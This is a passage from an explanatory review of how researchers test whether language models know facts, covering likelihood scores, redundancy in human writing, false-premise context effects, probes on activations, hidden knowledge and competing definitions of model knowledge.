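Likelihood also depends on which truths people bother to state. The prediction that sentences are unlikely when they follow logically from the text before them turned out to be wrong. It assumed that writers avoid redundancy. After "I have two cats", for example, "I have a cat" is true but adds nothing, so a writer who avoids redundancy would rarely write it. If all writers behaved this way, a model's probabilities could be used to identify sentences that follow logically from earlier text.

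Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested this idea on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. For a sentence $x$ followed by a sentence $y$, they computed

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log P(xy) - \log P(x\,\text{end}) - \log P(yy) + \log P(y\,\text{end})$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The first two terms compare continuing with $y$ after $x$ to stopping there, and the last two make the same comparison when $y$ follows itself. Saying the same sentence twice is completely redundant, so the score should be close to zero if $x$ implies $y$, and higher if it does not.

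On four large collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated implied sentences from others better than chance, but implied sentences had higher scores, contrary to the original prediction. The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text. However, sentences that tested the logical use of "and" and "or" followed the original prediction.

To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in real text. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was "Not an orange- a lemon." In their samples, 0.24% of Wikipedia sentences and 1.88% of sentences in news articles followed from the five sentences before them. By a conservative calculation, if writers avoided redundancy, at most about one sentence in 22,000 would do so. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier point,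 and about 36% were summaries or conclusions.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since it does not account for why "and" and "or" behave differently. Merrill and colleagues also point out that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

The finding means that researchers running factual tests can't assume that being true, or even obviously true, makes a sentence more likely or less likely. Writers omit some obvious facts and repeat others for emphasis. These habits affect every paraphrase of a fact, because they concern what people say rather than how they word it.

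### The effect of the text before a statement

A statement's likelihood also changes with what comes before it, even though the model's stored information stays the same. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, measured surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so that a higher number means a less expected word. They give this example:

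| Text before the final word | Final word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Malta is | Brasília | 18.1 |
| The capital of Malta is | Valletta | 0.16 |
| The capital of Malta is Brasília. The capital of Malta is | Valletta | 2.5 |
| Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore the capital of Malta is | Valletta | 12.8 |

If the logarithms are natural, the false premise lowers the probability of the correct answer from 85% to 8%, and adding "since" and "therefore" lowers it to about three in a million. The model still encodes the capital of Malta, but it reasonably predicts that a text that has just given "Brasília" as the answer will repeat it.

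Paraphrases can introduce such a context by accident. "Contrary to popular belief, the capital of Australia is" leads the reader to expect a surprising answer, and "As every tourist assumes, the capital of Australia is" leads the reader to expect a wrong one. Both might pass a loose check of meaning. Researchers should remove such phrasings because they change what a sensible writer would say next and may shift the likelihoods of true and false statements in opposite directions.

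Shi and colleagues also found that a model's likelihoods can fail to reflect a contradiction that the model identifies when asked. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", a Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although this contradicts the first sentence. When shown both sentences and asked about them, the same model correctly identified the contradiction. The researchers suggest that surprisal partly reflects which words are common or tend to appear together.

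So neither likelihood nor prompting is always the more sensitive method.

### Probes and outputs

If outputs can miss knowledge in both forms, it makes sense to look inside the model next. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to estimate something about the text, such as whether it is true. Researchers train the probe on statements they know to be true or false and test it on others.

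In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with output probabilities on two models. The BoolQ dataset contains yes-or-no questions, SciQ contains science exam questions with one right and one wrong option, and CREAK contains true and false claims. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 50 on SciQ and CREAK.

| Questions and model | Output probabilities | Probe |
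|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe did better every time, but only by about one point on BoolQ. On CREAK the difference was up to 20 points, because the output probabilities were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template per experiment. Other formats they tried made no striking difference, but they think better prompts are likely to exist, especially for CREAK.

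The individual answers mostly do not fit the description of a model that represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with high confidence on both sides. In most disagreements, at least one of them was uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. The two methods also did well on partly different questions. Combining them was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the output probabilities contained some information that the probe had missed.

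The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the model gets none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on questions with correct answers, its outputs were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Some of the apparent gap in accuracy between probes and model outputs is therefore due to the probe's training.

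### Hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that likelihood misses encoded knowledge. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label released a musician's work and who wrote a book. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. For each scoring method, they calculated how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one.

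One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This Volvo is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores for six answers, and only the first two are correct.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
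| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

No rule for aggregating probabilities across wordings of the answer would correct the first column. The two correct answers have a total probability of about 0.012, compared with 0.762 for the three that name BMW. Their maximum is also far lower, and their mean log probability is lower still, because "Volvo Buses" has almost no probability.

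The probe ranked answers better than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output method, a relative difference equivalent to getting 70% of pairs right instead of 50%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output method was always the probability the model assigned to "True" when given a question and an answer, so the probe's advantage over the plain likelihood of the answer was larger than these figures.

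For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. On these questions, a likelihood test would very probably indicate that the model lacks the fact.

Two features of the design leave the size of the gap uncertain. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions about the same four kinds of fact, so it may have learned general signs of a good answer to such questions, although the researchers made sure the training questions did not give away the test answers. They also used only one wording of each question, to save computing time, even though their definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases. Some of what they call hidden knowledge might therefore appear in the output if the question were worded differently. Repeating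 the study with ten paraphrases per question would show how much of the 40% gap closes when scores are averaged over them.

Wording also affects probes. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* compared five kinds of confidence estimate on eight Falcon and Mistral models and found trained probes the most reliable. The paper treats a statement's average log-probability as a weak baseline because it measures confidence in the wording as well as in the claim. The study also tested about eight paraphrases of each statement, all of which had passed a check of meaning in both directions, and found that the models' confidence was often unstable across them.

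The paper argues that any of these methods can mislead if a researcher tests only one way of asserting a fact. A researcher could average a probe's estimates over paraphrases, as with log-likelihoods, or train the probe to give the same estimate for every paraphrase. However, this consistency would not show that the probe tracks truth, because a probe that always classified popular beliefs as true would also be consistent across paraphrases.

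### Whether probes detect truth

A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data. If the true statements are also more likely, or their words more closely associated, the probe may learn likelihood or word association instead. Its output would then add little information to the log-likelihood. Marks and Tegmark report that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not", as one would expect if they had learned word association.

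Their experiments address this objection. They trained one probe on text that stated no facts, where the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. This probe did well on the plain Spanish statements, in which truth and likelihood go together, but worse than chance where the two were opposed. Probes trained on true and false statements often generalized across topics and sentence structures, and did so better when trained on both statements and their opposites. So LLaMA-2's activations contain some information about truth that likelihood does not provide.

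That information may not be present in every model or in every layer of a model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter version, the activations separated true from false statements about cities in one direction and the negations of those statements in the opposite direction. A feature that tracks whether two names are associated would produce the same pattern. In later layers, the two directions aligned. A researcher who probes the wrong layer could therefore mistake association for truth.

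A probe may also find information that the model never uses. To check, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activations along the direction that a probe had found, then asked the model whether a Spanish translation was true or false. The change affected its answers. With one type of probe trained on city statements and their negations, adding the direction moved the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to false statements 81% of the way towards its answers to true ones. Subtracting it moved the answers to true statements 95% of the way towards the answers to false ones.

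However, the direction learned from merely likely text also worked, with effects of 68% and 27%. The Spanish statements were a poor choice for separating truth from likelihood, since the two correlate at 0.95 in them. Repeating the test on negated statements would be more informative.

Experiments with simple, uncontroversial facts can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. For example, "Paris is in France" is both true and commonly believed. Questions like those in *TruthfulQA* are more useful because the true answer and the popular one differ. If a probe ranked the true answers higher on such questions without any training on them, that would be much better evidence that it tracks truth rather than common belief.

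### What it means for a model to know a fact

Whether a higher average likelihood shows knowledge also depends on what "knowledge" means, and researchers have not settled on a definition for language models. Gekhman and colleagues, who cite a 2024 paper by Fierro and colleagues on this point, therefore define knowledge relative to a scoring method. For a set $Q$ of paraphrases of a question, they calculate

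$$K = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{answer pairs ranked correctly for } q}{\text{all answer pairs}}$$

where each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. A model has perfect knowledge of the fact only if $K = 1$.

$K$ is close to paraphrase averaging, but it averages rankings instead of scores. In the invented example, "Canberra" scored higher than "Sydney" in four of the five templates, so $K$ is 0.8 if each template counts as one paraphrase of the question. The mean log-likelihood also favours Canberra, while the maximum favours Sydney. The mean can disagree with the majority of templates, however, because one very large difference can outweigh four small ones. $K$ counts each template equally, whatever the size of the difference.

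Comparing only two cities is also a much weaker test than the definition, which compares the correct answer with every plausible wrong one. A model that ranks Canberra above Sydney might still rank Melbourne above both.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* starts instead from the idea that a model has encoded a fact, and not just memorised sentences that state it, if its confidence stays the same when the wording changes. A researcher can test this with a consistency score, provided they also check that the consistent answer is right. A mean cannot test it, because a mix of very high and very low scores can have the same mean as a set of moderate ones.

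Stricter definitions of knowledge include conditions that no set of paraphrases covers. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France would normally also know that it is a city in France, and Gekhman and colleagues say that a fuller definition might require this of a model. Philosophers have traditionally also required a true belief to be justified, which rules out lucky guesses. It is not obvious what justification would mean for a model, but its training text is a reasonable place to look.

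| The model knows the fact if ... | Evidence that could support this |
|---|---|
| it gives the fact a high score in at least one wording | Maximum, with equal chances for the false statement |
| it favours the truth on average over a chosen set of wordings | Mean of the differences in score |
| it ranks the truth higher in most wordings | Share of templates won |
| it gives the right answer in every wording | Consistency together with accuracy |
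| it also gets right what follows from the fact | Tests of related facts |
| its answer comes from having learned the fact | Control of the training text |

The choice of definition affects which mistakes a test makes. The test can miss a fact that the model has encoded, as with the Volvo bus. It can also indicate knowledge that the model doesn't have, as when a model scores "Paris is the capital of France" highly only because the two names often appear together. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other, as with the strict and lenient ways of counting in ParaRel.

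A higher mean for a true statement is stronger evidence that a model has encoded the fact when it occurs much more often for encoded facts than for others. Suppose that a model has encoded half of the facts in a test, and that the true statement has the higher mean for 90% of these and, through association, for 60% of the others. A higher mean then raises the probability that the model has encoded a given fact from 50% to only 60%, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. A lower mean reduces the probability from 50% to 20%, so it is more informative.

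Adding more paraphrases would barely lower the 60%, since every paraphrase contains the same association. Choosing false statements whose words are just as closely associated might lower it to 20%, and a higher mean would then raise the probability to 82%. The researcher can estimate these rates only with a model whose training text is known, because the researcher must know which facts the model had a chance to learn.
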